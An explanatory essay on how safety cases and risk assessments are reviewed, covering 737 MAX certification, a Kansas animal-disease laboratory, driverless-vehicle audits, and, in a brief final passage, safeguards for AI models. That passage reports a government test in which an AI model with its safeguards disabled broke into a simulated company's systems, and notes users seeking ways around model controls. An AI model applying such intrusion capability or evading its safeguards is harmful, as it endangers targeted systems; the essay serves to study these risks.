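On the accident flights, the same false sensor reading also set off other warnings, including a stall warning. MCAS could act again a few seconds after the pilot had corrected it, so crews faced repeated movements of the stabiliser. If they used the cutout switches before returning the stabiliser to a normal position, they had to move it back by turning a wheel by hand. The force needed increased with speed and with how far the stabiliser was out of position.

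Some pilots and officials have argued that a competent crew could have saved both aircraft by following the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Some evidence supports this. The day before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Recovery was therefore possible, but the safety assessment depended on nearly every crew recovering quickly. The FAA also relied on pilots after the first crash. In November 2018 it ordered changes to the flight manual that told crews which procedure to use, and the second aircraft crashed four months later.

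### What nobody reassessed, and what the FAA did not know

Boeing should have restarted the safety assessment after a change as large as the one to MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as MCAS changed. Boeing had not adequately reviewed its assumptions or identified the possible effect on the crew's workload. It also did not assess MCAS under the rule on equipment that flight crews use. Boeing checked the aircraft's behaviour with the stabiliser out of position using three seconds of movement at the ordinary trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster.

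The FAA's rules for modified aircraft made such gaps easier to miss. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the changed parts and the areas they affect meet the applicable requirements, but need not reassess the rest. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. It judged the rule effective for separate changes but inadequate for their cumulative effects and for how new functions interact with old ones. An audit that checks only compliance would not report this flaw in the rule itself.

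The regulator also lacked information. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. As a result, the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need was not fully aware of the function. The panel that reviewed the certification said that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that Boeing had given the details piecemeal to disconnected groups. It believed that if FAA specialists had had all the details, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilot's main pitch control. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) was less careful, describing the panel as finding that Boeing had withheld key information.

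In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. Only one of the pilots was prosecuted, and a jury later acquitted him. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, had already strongly criticized Boeing and the FAA. The factors it identified included production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, and a culture of concealment, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

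### How much of this was delegation?

American law lets the FAA delegate examination and testing to qualified people outside the agency. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, under which selected Boeing employees approve documents and determine compliance with regulations on the FAA's behalf. Only the FAA can issue the certificate for a new aircraft type. The arrangement gives the FAA expertise it could not easily hire, but the reviewers work for a company that profits from quick approval.

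Many of the errors in both cases did not depend on who did the review. The 787's nail test was weak evidence, and both Boeing's and the FAA's engineers missed this. On the MAX, the four-second figure came from FAA guidance, and the Changed Product Rule was also the FAA's. If the agency had done all the work itself and applied the same guidance, it might well have accepted the same assumptions.

Other problems came from how the FAA delegated. The office that supervised Boeing handed over a high share of the approvals for the MAX and had too few experienced specialists. It knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also heard reports of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, but wrote that delegating a high share of approvals need not compromise safety if the regulator stays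 involved. The House staff listed "conflicted representation" among their main factors. But a committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective.

The 787 is better evidence than the MAX on whether taking work back from the manufacturer helps, because the FAA's staff read the 787 assessment themselves. It suggests that this helps only if the regulator's reviewers are prepared to challenge assumptions. On the MAX, delegation made such challenges less likely, because people at the FAA who might have objected never saw the whole function.

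### Changes since the crashes

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new flight-control software before the MAX could fly passengers again in the United States. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each steep-angle event, and the pilot can always overcome it with the control column.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the crew. The FAA may not delegate a finding on a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour. The FAA must also approve the employees a manufacturer selects to act on the FAA's behalf, and the law prohibits interference with their work. These provisions closely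 match what went wrong with MCAS, but they would have done less for the 787, where the false assumption was about how battery cells behave.

The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) requires aircraft manufacturers to run a formal system for finding and managing hazards, as airlines already had to. The panel had suggested such a system as one way to make safety staff independent of designers, though how independent they become will depend on the company.

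The rules for safety assessment changed more slowly. An advisory committee recommended new ones in August 2002, and European regulators adopted them in October 2003, according to NIST's *FAA Advisory Circular 25.671-1* (2024). The FAA did not follow until August 2024, when it issued *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect that September. Until then, American manufacturers could choose between the old guidance, which the panel called "geriatric", and a draft that the agency had never formally issued.

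The 2024 rule makes the criteria more consistent across an aircraft's systems and writes into regulation that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. It also covers hidden faults, which can go unnoticed until they combine with a second fault to cause an emergency. Sofema Online's *Consideration Reference Notice of Proposed Change to FAA* quotes the proposed requirement to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could be hidden. The reform is worthwhile, but neither case here involved that problem. The ban on single failures applies only after engineers have recognised that a failure would be catastrophic, and Boeing had not recognised this for MCAS or for a short circuit in a battery cell.

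Critics also doubt that the reforms have made the manufacturer's reviewers independent enough. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress created through the 2020 law reported that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against these reviewers, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and layoff rankings. In January 2024, a fuselage panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. A better safety assessment would not have prevented this, because the aircraft had not been built to its approved design.

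The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's delegation for three years from June 2025. That September it also let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, which the agency had been issuing itself. These certificates confirm that each aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Under a separate part of the delegation, Boeing's employees still make some judgements about the design itself for the FAA, within the limits set by the 2020 law.

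## The Kansas animal-disease laboratory, reviewed before it was built

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) is a laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, designed to hold foot-and-mouth virus and other dangerous livestock pathogens. Before it was built, outside reviewers examined a numerical assessment of its risks and rejected the main result, whereas reviewers of the 787 and the 737 MAX let weak assumptions pass. The NBAF reviewers were two committees of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science.

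### A virus kept off the mainland

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads among cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals but rarely infects people. Nearly every exposed animal catches it, according to *Biological Research* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The United States has had no outbreak since 1929. From 1937 the law kept research on the disease off the mainland, and from 1954 scientists did this work on Plum Island, near Long Island, where no livestock live outside the laboratory.

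In January 2009 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose Kansas, in the heart of the beef industry, as the site for Plum Island's replacement. It argued that better containment had made mainland work safe, and Canada already did such work on its mainland. The GAO criticised DHS for how it modelled the virus's spread through the air and for neglecting an outbreak's effects on the domestic market. Congress then barred DHS from committing construction money until DHS had completed a risk assessment for the site and the National Research Council had reviewed the assessment.

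The law set no maximum acceptable risk. It required a review, but the review did not have to be favourable. The reviewers had to judge whether the assessment was adequate and valid. They could not produce their own estimate or say whether Kansas was a sensible place for the laboratory.

### How the assessors built the estimate

DHS first planned to focus its risk assessment on an airborne cloud of foot-and-mouth virus. In a letter of March 2010, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010), the first committee told DHS to include wastewater, solid waste and *fomites*, objects such as boots that can carry a virus. These had been major routes in recent escapes from other laboratories. The committee also asked for an analysis of the more dangerous pathogens the laboratory would hold. DHS accepted the changes before its contractors began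 work.

The method was clearest in the 2012 version. The contractors estimated how much virus each part of the building would contain, then considered four ways it could escape: through the air, in liquid waste, in solid waste, or on or inside a person. They drew an *event tree* for each route. Unlike a fault tree, an event tree starts with the hazard and moves forward through each barrier, such as a filter, a waste steriliser or a worker's shower. The tree splits at every barrier into success and failure. The contractors gave each branch a probability and estimated how much virus would get past. Multiplying along a path through the tree gives the probability and size of one kind of release. Multiplying that probability by the number of times a year the situation arises gives a yearly rate.

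Other models estimated whether a release would infect an animal, how the infection would spread between herds, and what the outbreak would cost. In 2010 the spread model covered only seven states and assumed that officials could find and cull 120 to 720 herds a day. The first committee did not believe they could cull that many.

### Two results, a thousand times apart

In 2010 DHS described the risk from the laboratory as extremely low compared with the risk of the virus arriving from elsewhere, but it had not estimated that other risk. It had also not added up its own figures over the laboratory's life. The first committee added them up and found that the chance of an escape that caused an infection approached 70% over 50 years, with a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion, according to the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*. The committee thought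 the true risk could be significantly higher, partly because the contractors had left out the daily washing of animal pens, which throws virus into the air.

Congress ordered a revised assessment and a second review. The results below come from the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), except for the yearly equivalent of the 70% figure and the stage of the first design.

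| | 2010 assessment | 2012 update |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the design | 15% complete | 65% complete |
| Event | Release that causes an outbreak | Any accidental release |
| Chance over 50 years | Nearly 70% | About 0.11% |
| Chance per year | About 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Most likely causes | Fomites, and workers without respirators | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

The yearly figures differ by a factor of about 1,100. The real gap is wider, because the 2012 figure includes releases that infect nothing.

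### One pathway: virus in a worker's airways

One of the event trees that the second committee checked starts with a worker breathing in virus in a room of infected animals. The worker then leaves the building and passes the virus to a cow. The first barrier is an N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters particles, which the contractors assumed would fail 2.5% of the time.

Suppose that a working respirator lets through 5% of the virus and a failed one lets through all of it. If respirators fail 2.5% of the time, workers inhale on average 0.025 × 1 + 0.975 × 0.05, or about 7% of what they would inhale without a mask. If respirators fail 25% of the time, the average rises to 29%, and a worker gets the full dose ten times as often. At a failure rate of 75%, the average is 76%. The rest of the tree multiplies this average.

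The higher rates come from studies that the contractors themselves cited. One found failures of about 25% when masks fitted poorly. The contractors divided this by ten, to 2.5%, because the laboratory would require masks to fit. To support the 2.5%, they also cited a study of respirator use in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, where the failure rate was about 75%. They also had data from laboratory tests of the filters, but the National Research Council objected that such tests leave out head movements and unusual face shapes. Handling large animals is also hard physical work.

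The committee doubted that the respirators were necessary. In experiments at Plum Island and at Pirbright, a British laboratory, showering and changing clothes were enough to keep workers from carrying a couple of strains of the virus to other animals. Foot-and-mouth laboratories elsewhere did not require respirators. The committee suspected that DHS had added the rule because workers without them accounted for about half of the 70% in the first assessment. If respirators were unnecessary, the 70% may have overstated the risk from workers, even though the 2.5% was too low.

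### Why the committee rejected the lower figure

Respirators were one example of a wider problem with how the update estimated human error. The first assessment had identified human error as the most likely cause of a release, and the first committee had agreed. In the update, the contractors used very low error rates that did not appear to come from published studies or experience. On at least one pathway, they assumed that the laboratory's workers would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled people in similar facilities. DHS had not supplied the training plans that might have justified this assumption, although Congress had required them. As with Boeing's assumption about how fast pilots react, a reviewer can check such a figure by asking who measured it, on what task, and under what conditions.

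The contractors also treated all events as independent, the same assumption that undermined the first failure figures for the UK EPR. A single power failure could both stop the ventilation and disable an alarm, but the committee found that the event trees left out power failures. The contractors also assumed that equipment either worked perfectly or didn't work at all, so their calculation left out partial failures, such as a steriliser that kills most but not all of the virus without triggering an alarm.

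Some of the data were old or incomplete. For spills, the contractors assumed about 36,000 infectious units of virus per millilitre. They relied on a 1966 paper to choose the cells in which to measure the virus. The committee said modern concentrations are typically 100,000 to 10 million, and occasionally 100 million. It called the assumed figure too low by at least a factor of 100, although the low end of its own range is only about three times that figure. For airborne virus, the contractors used two sources and left out at least four other studies that had found much higher concentrations.

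Several modest errors of this kind can greatly change the estimated risk. The contractors rated natural disasters about 20 times more likely to cause a release than accidents in operation, which implies that operating accidents would cause a release with a probability of about 1 in a million per year. If three inputs on every operating pathway were each ten times too low, the chance of a release over 50 years would be about 5%, and with four such inputs it would be about 40%. The committee did not make this calculation, but it warned that errors of this size, multiplied together, could change the result by many orders of magnitude.

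Other errors made the risk look too high. For earthquakes, the contractors used slow ground shaking, although a low building is more vulnerable to rapid shaking. This raised the estimated probability of a damaging earthquake by a factor of about 20. They also underestimated the building's strength. The committee therefore distrusted the ranking of causes as well as the total. Managers who believed the ranking might have spent money on earthquake protection when spending it on training would have done more good.

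### Rejecting a number without replacing it

The second committee called the updated risk assessment a substantial improvement but also "an insufficient basis on which to judge the risks". It did not give a correct estimate of the risk. Few comparable laboratories exist, so nobody had much of an operating record to check an estimate against.

The committee could still show that the evidence did not support 0.11%. It didn't need to know how often respirators would fail in Kansas to see that a study reporting 75% does not support 2.5%, or the true chance of a joint failure to see that the contractors had no grounds for assuming independence. These criticisms did not prove the figure false. The true risk might have been close to 0.11%, with errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

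An official who has to decide could fairly object that this is not much help. The committee's answer was a thorough sensitivity analysis of the doubtful inputs, which it considered normal practice and achievable. The analysis would have shown which assumptions mattered most, and so which ones DHS should test or design around. It would not necessarily have settled whether to build, because a range from a fraction of 1% to 40% could support either side.

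### What the drawings could show

Between the two assessments, the designers added full backups and monitoring equipment for the systems that handle exhaust air and waste. They also strengthened the containment areas against tornadoes, using a design wind speed of 228 miles per hour, a standard that DHS compared with the nuclear industry's. The committee accepted that these improvements might explain part of the fall in estimated risk. But the contractors had not consistently included them in their calculations, and their tornado analysis left out some of the strengthening.

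Committee members used drawings that were 65% complete to check that critical equipment was present and that the waste calculations were cautious. They traced how people, animals and materials would enter and leave, and found the routes logical. They also compared the plans with other modern laboratories, and concluded that the design appeared sound and in line with international standards. However, the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning* states that these comments are not an evaluation of the laboratory's safety, because a formal engineering review was outside the committee's task. DHS had not finished the operating procedures, training programme or emergency plans. The contractors had assumed that all of these would be good, and that vaccines and disease surveillance would improve considerably before the planned opening in 2020.

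### The decision to build

DHS replied that the low figure reflected better design and planning, and that the committee had affirmed the design. It described the criticisms as questions about "the assumptions used to capture the uncertainties of risk" and promised to address them in later assessments. This reply made the review sound more favorable than it was. The committee had approved of the drawings only within narrow limits and had found the assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects".

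Agri-Pulse's *Kansas lawmakers urge construction of bio defense facility* (2012) reported that Kansas's two senators and its governor issued a joint statement on the day the review came out in June 2012. DHS asked for another National Research Council study, on whether the country needed such a laboratory, but ruled out reconsidering the site. The ground-breaking followed in 2015, according to KSAL's *Animal Disease Facility Still Not Fully Operational*. The second review had not stopped the project, and the law had never required the project to stop after a negative review.

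### Finished, but not ready for the virus

Laboratories work at four biosafety levels. Foot-and-mouth virus requires level 3, and level 4 is for pathogens such as Nipah virus, which can kill people and has no established treatment. A laboratory must pass inspections and register with the federal government before it can work with select agents, the most tightly regulated pathogens.

Around the start of 2023, a headline on the *News and Outreach* page of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) announced that commissioning was complete. Commissioning is the testing that shows whether a finished building's systems work as intended. In May 2023 officials held a ribbon-cutting for the $1.25 billion building, and Food Safety News' *USDA turns the lights on at the new bio-level 4 lab* (2023) reported that work with dangerous pathogens might begin in about a year. That month USDA, which was due to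 take over the laboratory, asked an outside organisation to check it. The problems identified included interruptions in the air supply, rooms that did not seal properly and missing gates for controlling animals. USDA nevertheless took over the building in February 2024.

The USDA Office of Inspector General (2026) reported in July that DHS had not properly configured or commissioned the facility for high-containment work with animals or for select agent approval. USDA had accepted the laboratory without a complete commissioning report. The Inspector General put the financial impact at $78.4 million as of April 2026.

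As with the misplaced cables at Vogtle, neither risk assessment could have found a badly sealed room. The missing gates may be a gap in the design itself, although the second committee had found the planned routes for animals logical. These faults do not show which probability was closer to the truth, since the high-containment rooms were not yet in use. Even ten years of work without an outbreak would be weak evidence, because a laboratory with a 70% chance of causing an outbreak over 50 years would still have a 79% chance of causing none in its first ten.

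In August 2026 the laboratory was operating only at levels 1 and 2. USDA said level 3 would be operational by the end of the year and gave no date for level 4.

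## Driverless vehicles and the audit of their safety cases

The Kansas laboratory could run for decades without producing enough evidence to check its risk estimate, but a fleet of driverless cars builds an operating record within months. The developer still has to decide whether the cars are safe enough before it removes the human driver. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published its criteria for this decision, and an outside firm has audited how it manages its safety case. Waymo announced the audit's results in November 2025, while a Texas school district was counting Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses.

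### Why test driving was not enough

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the formula for failure-free testing to that rate. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

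This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. The other calculations allow for failures:

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
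| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row applies to cars that really are 20% better, and gives the test an 80% chance of showing it. If the cars had a death rate only 5% lower, the test would need 215 billion miles. By 2015, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

The table also suggests a way around the problem, which Bishop (2016) pointed out within days in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list. Testers could measure crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will keep some crashes from killing people whoever is driving. A hundred cars could then cover the necessary distance, about a million miles, in a year. This works fairly well for people inside the car, but less well for pedestrians, whom seat belts and airbags don't protect. A driverless car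 might also avoid most minor collisions and still make a rare, severe mistake that human drivers don't make.

Strictly speaking, each software update resets the count of failure-free miles to zero. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". They recommended simulation, staged scenarios and pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as evidence arrived. They warned that some uncertainty would still remain.

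*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes acceptance criteria for a vehicle's total performance, which require data from actual operation, from criteria for particular scenarios. Before launch, a developer can test the vehicle in those scenarios but can only predict its total performance. The prediction depends on argument and on trust in the developer's process, so auditors examine the argument and the process.

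### What an auditor examines before the driver leaves

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, describes what the safety case for a driverless vehicle should contain. It lists many topics, from sensor faults and maintenance to the behaviour of pedestrians, and the developer has to address each one or, for many, justify leaving it out. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. An assessor independent of the developer checks the case. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim remains true in use. For example, if the case includes a claim that the car yields at crossings, the developer has to count the times it fails to yield, even when nobody gets hurt.

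A *safety management system* is the set of procedures by which a company finds hazards, assesses changes, decides who can stop a release, and learns from incidents. An auditor reads the procedures and then follows a few real cases through them. The auditor might pick a near miss and ask who analysed it, what they changed, and how they knew the change worked. A good result suggests that the company is more likely to notice its own mistakes, but it is only indirect evidence that the car will brake for a child.

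Simulation can cover far more driving than any test fleet, but its results are reliable only if the simulator is accurate. An auditor can check this by having the developer reproduce track tests in simulation and compare the simulated braking distances and sensor readings with the real ones, using tolerances fixed beforehand. The behaviour of other people is harder to validate, because simulated drivers and pedestrians react as a model predicts, and real people may react differently.

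Track tests let an auditor stage dangerous events, such as a dummy stepping out from behind a parked van, as often as needed. Road tests expose the vehicle to events that nobody thought to stage, but dangerous ones are rare.

### The European and United Nations rules

EU Regulation 2022/1426 makes much of this a condition of approval for fully automated vehicles. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, these systems are so complex that manufacturers must supplement performance tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, assesses those documents and the simulation tools, and confirms the results with track and road tests.

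The manufacturer defines the acceptance criterion. The regulation's example is one death per 10 million hours of operation, which is one death per 250 million miles at the average speed of 25 miles per hour that RAND assumes. The American death rate with human drivers is about 2.7 times as high. Demonstrating the criterion directly would take about 750 million miles of driving without a death, so in practice a manufacturer has to argue that its vehicles meet it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes that the regulation takes human driving as its baseline but does not make clear how manufacturers should handle anything beyond net accident statistics.

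The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted worldwide rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have audited safety management systems, use credible test environments and monitor their vehicles after launch, and the vehicles must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. China's delegate said her country's regulation would add more detailed provisions.

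The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Parties to the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes the secretary of the responsible working party as expecting the rules to take effect in January 2027. WAM gave "roughly one month", but the secretary's date fits the usual waiting period of about six months under the 1958 agreement. In October 2026, the rules had been adopted but were not yet in force under that agreement. GlobalAutoRegs lists amendments that the European Commission was already proposing, including harmonised provisions for auditing management systems and an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

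### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes twelve criteria that the company applies to each new combination of software, vehicle and operating area. Some concern whether processes such as hazard analysis, cybersecurity and bug resolution are complete, and others concern how the car drives.

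To test collision avoidance, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start, such as a car pulling out of a side street. It compares the outcomes with those of a benchmark, such as its model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score. To predict the overall collision rate, analysts combine real collisions with simulations of what would have happened in near misses. They then compare that rate with a human benchmark adjusted for similar conditions.

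Another criterion covers traffic law. Waymo has to identify the applicable rules and translate them into testable requirements. The software must reach minimum scores in predefined groups of scenarios. For the behaviours it has prioritised, Waymo also compares a predicted rate of violations with a target.

Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, so they are criteria in the auditor's sense. Favarò and colleagues don't publish them. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measurements to use, and they don't claim that the twelve criteria are sufficient alone. Waymo also doesn't combine the results into one risk figure, which Favarò and colleagues consider unachievable at present. Senior managers weigh the twelve reports together and make a recommendation to a Safety Board, which decides.

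The board can also approve a release with limits on weather, cities and total mileage, and introduce it in stages, much as operators raised the power at Vogtle in steps. A separate team of safety experts writes the safety case and an internal reviewer checks it for bias, but everyone involved in the release decision works for Waymo.

### What TÜV SÜD confirmed

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, did the outside check. It had already reviewed Waymo's programme for dealing with police and fire crews. As Waymo (2025) announced, TÜV SÜD then spent several months auditing two more programmes, using different criteria for each.

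| | Safety case programme | Remote assistance programme |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How Waymo writes claims, identifies evidence and manages the case | How staff give stuck cars extra information, including their training |
| Criterion | Best practice from AVSC, an industry consortium, and the standard ISO 15026-2 | AVSC best practice |
| Method | Review of policies, with implementation checks that included interviews | Review of policies and practices, with a site visit of several days |
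| Conclusion | Follows the guidance and satisfies the standard | Policies and practices follow the guidance |

This is useful evidence because a company that invents its argument after deciding to launch would struggle to show an auditor how it chose its claims and evidence. The site visit also let TÜV SÜD watch remote staff at work, and the PCAOB ranks evidence from observation above evidence from asking people.

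But Waymo did not report any conclusion that its targets were strict enough, that the evidence met them, or that the cars were safe. ISO 15026-2 sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of an assurance case, and a well-structured case can contain weak evidence. The criteria also came partly from the industry. When TÜV SÜD reviewed the first-responder programme, Waymo (2024) said it had spent years informing industry best practices. Waymo's claim that the 2025 audits verify "over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence" goes well beyond their scope.

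A month later, on 20 December 2025, power failures hit San Francisco and Waymo cars stopped in traffic lanes and intersections. California's regulator asked Waymo how many had stopped, for how long and why. Waymo had publicly attributed delays to a surge in requests for remote staff to confirm what cars should do at dark traffic lights. This was a common-cause failure across a fleet. A remote assistance centre that handles each request well can still be too small when hundreds arrive together. The Commission's proposed recovery plan addresses this kind of event.

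### Aurora's trucks

Aurora, which began hauling freight without drivers between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, has published the outline of its safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The claims supporting it are that the vehicles drive proficiently, fail safely, keep improving, withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and come from a trustworthy organisation. Each of these breaks down into narrower claims, so an outsider can look for any that are missing.

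The outline does not include the evidence. Before the launch, Aurora reported its progress as the percentage of work completed on its claims. That is a sensible way to manage a project, but it does not measure how strong the case is.

Within weeks of the launch, Aurora put a human observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, which was concerned about prototype parts in the truck. Aurora maintained that the observer was not necessary for safety. Nobody outside the two companies could tell who was right without the evidence behind Aurora's claims about the vehicle.

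### Fewer crashes, and the school buses

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes in four cities up to January 2025 with human drivers' crashes in the same areas. The human figures came from police records, adjusted for unreported crashes and for where Waymo's cars drive. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury.

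Waymo employees wrote the study, but a peer-reviewed journal published it. Outsiders can also check the crash count, because companies must report such crashes to the federal government. The human benchmark is more open to argument, because each adjustment to it is a choice. Still, errors in the adjustments would have to be very large to explain a difference of this size.

The mileage is still too low for a reliable comparison of death rates. At the 2013 human rate, 56.7 million miles would produce an average of 0.6 deaths, so a fleet with average human drivers would have a 54% chance of no deaths over that distance. By September 2025, Waymo had reported 127 million miles, less than half of RAND's minimum.

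The school bus problem did not show up in these statistics. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus extends its stop arm and flashes its red lights. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 came in November, after Waymo told the district it had changed the software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo declined.

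In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to update their software. It reported no injuries, and its chief safety officer cited the low rate of pedestrian injuries while acknowledging that the cars should behave better around buses. Violations continued after the recall, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

### Could the audit have found the fault?

TÜV SÜD could have confirmed that Waymo had a criterion for traffic law, a manager responsible for it, and a procedure for setting targets. All of this could have been in order while the cars drove past buses. The audit covered how Waymo manages its safety case, and its announced scope did not include testing how the cars drive.

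An audit of the safety case's content would have had a much better chance of finding the problem. The auditor could have picked a few laws that protect children and traced each one through Waymo's process, asking for the testable requirement, the scenarios, the minimum score, the predicted violation rate and the latest count of violations on the road. Nobody had documented this kind of link between a rule and its test for the 787's battery. If Waymo had no scenarios in which a car stops for a bus and must then stay stopped, the auditor could have seen the gap in the documents. If Waymo had such scenarios and the software passed them, the auditor could have asked why the results on the road were different.

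Testing could also have found the fault. RAND's argument applies to deaths, which are rare, but a car often meets stopped school buses. To rule out a violation rate of 1 in 100, testers need 299 encounters without a violation. They could stage these on a closed track with a borrowed bus, varying the lighting, lanes, direction of approach and children's movements. An auditor still has to think of testing with school buses, but they are an obvious choice for a car that drives near schools.

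Better monitoring would have helped too. In Austin, much of the evidence came from cameras on the district's own buses. Under Waymo's criterion for field safety, a new source of risk can lead to complete or partial suspension of the service, so the company's own framework allowed it to keep the cars away from buses for a few hours a day.

### Who should decide what is safe enough

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the first draft of UL 4600, has long argued that developers should not be the only judges of their own safety. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) also object to defining safety as fewer total casualties, because a fleet could lower the total while shifting risk onto pedestrians or children, or breaking traffic laws that a careful driver would obey. They want limits on such behaviour as well as a lower total.

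The Austin violations support this view, since they happened in a fleet with a very low rate of injuries. Waymo accepts part of it. Favarò and colleagues reject the choice between crash statistics and good behaviour in single events, and say both are necessary. The remaining disagreement is over who sets the limits and who can see them.

The choice of benchmark matters a great deal, and a company that chooses its own can choose an easier one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists several that a developer may use under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any part breaking. They include how the vehicle compares with similar established systems, whether it reduces risk overall, and whether further reductions are feasible. Even a comparison with human drivers depends on which crashes are counted. Kalra and Paddock put alcohol's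 share of fatal crashes at 41%. If a developer left those crashes out of the benchmark, and the miles driven stayed roughly the same, the rate to beat would fall to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and the failure-free distance would rise from 275 million miles to about 465 million.

Developers reply that it is too early for fixed numbers. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) notes that the industry has no consensus on how to establish readiness and offers the company's criteria as a starting point. A Waymo safety researcher had earlier warned against imposing "arcane rules" on new technology, according to The Verge Today. This is a reasonable argument against prescribing sensors or a single crash rate for every vehicle, but a much weaker one against requiring a company to state its targets, because the Safety Board has already approved those targets.

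Waymo also told The Verge that actual safety cases usually go to regulators and often contain "sensitive and business-critical information". Some of the evidence surely is sensitive, but in 2025 federal law did not require anyone to approve a safety case before a company launched driverless cars, so sharing one with a regulator was not equivalent to the review of the UK EPR. The UK regulator published the claimed failure probabilities and its objections to them while keeping the detailed design confidential. Waymo could likewise have published its target for stopping at school buses without revealing how its software works, and Austin's school district could have compared that target with its own count.

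## Safeguards against misuse of AI models, examined before release

Developers of AI models have to plan for deliberate misuse as well as accidents. Some users want help making a weapon or breaking into computer systems, and they look for ways around whatever controls the developer adds. A run of refused requests therefore provides much less assurance than a self-driving car's run of correct stops at school buses.

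*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case a developer can make for releasing a model. An inability case argues that the model cannot help a misuser enough to matter, while a mitigation case argues that it could, but that controls prevent it. Capability tests show which argument is available. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the research systems of a simulated company in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so the result is a reason to want good safeguards but doesn't show whether they work.

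### The controls, and the limits of early testing

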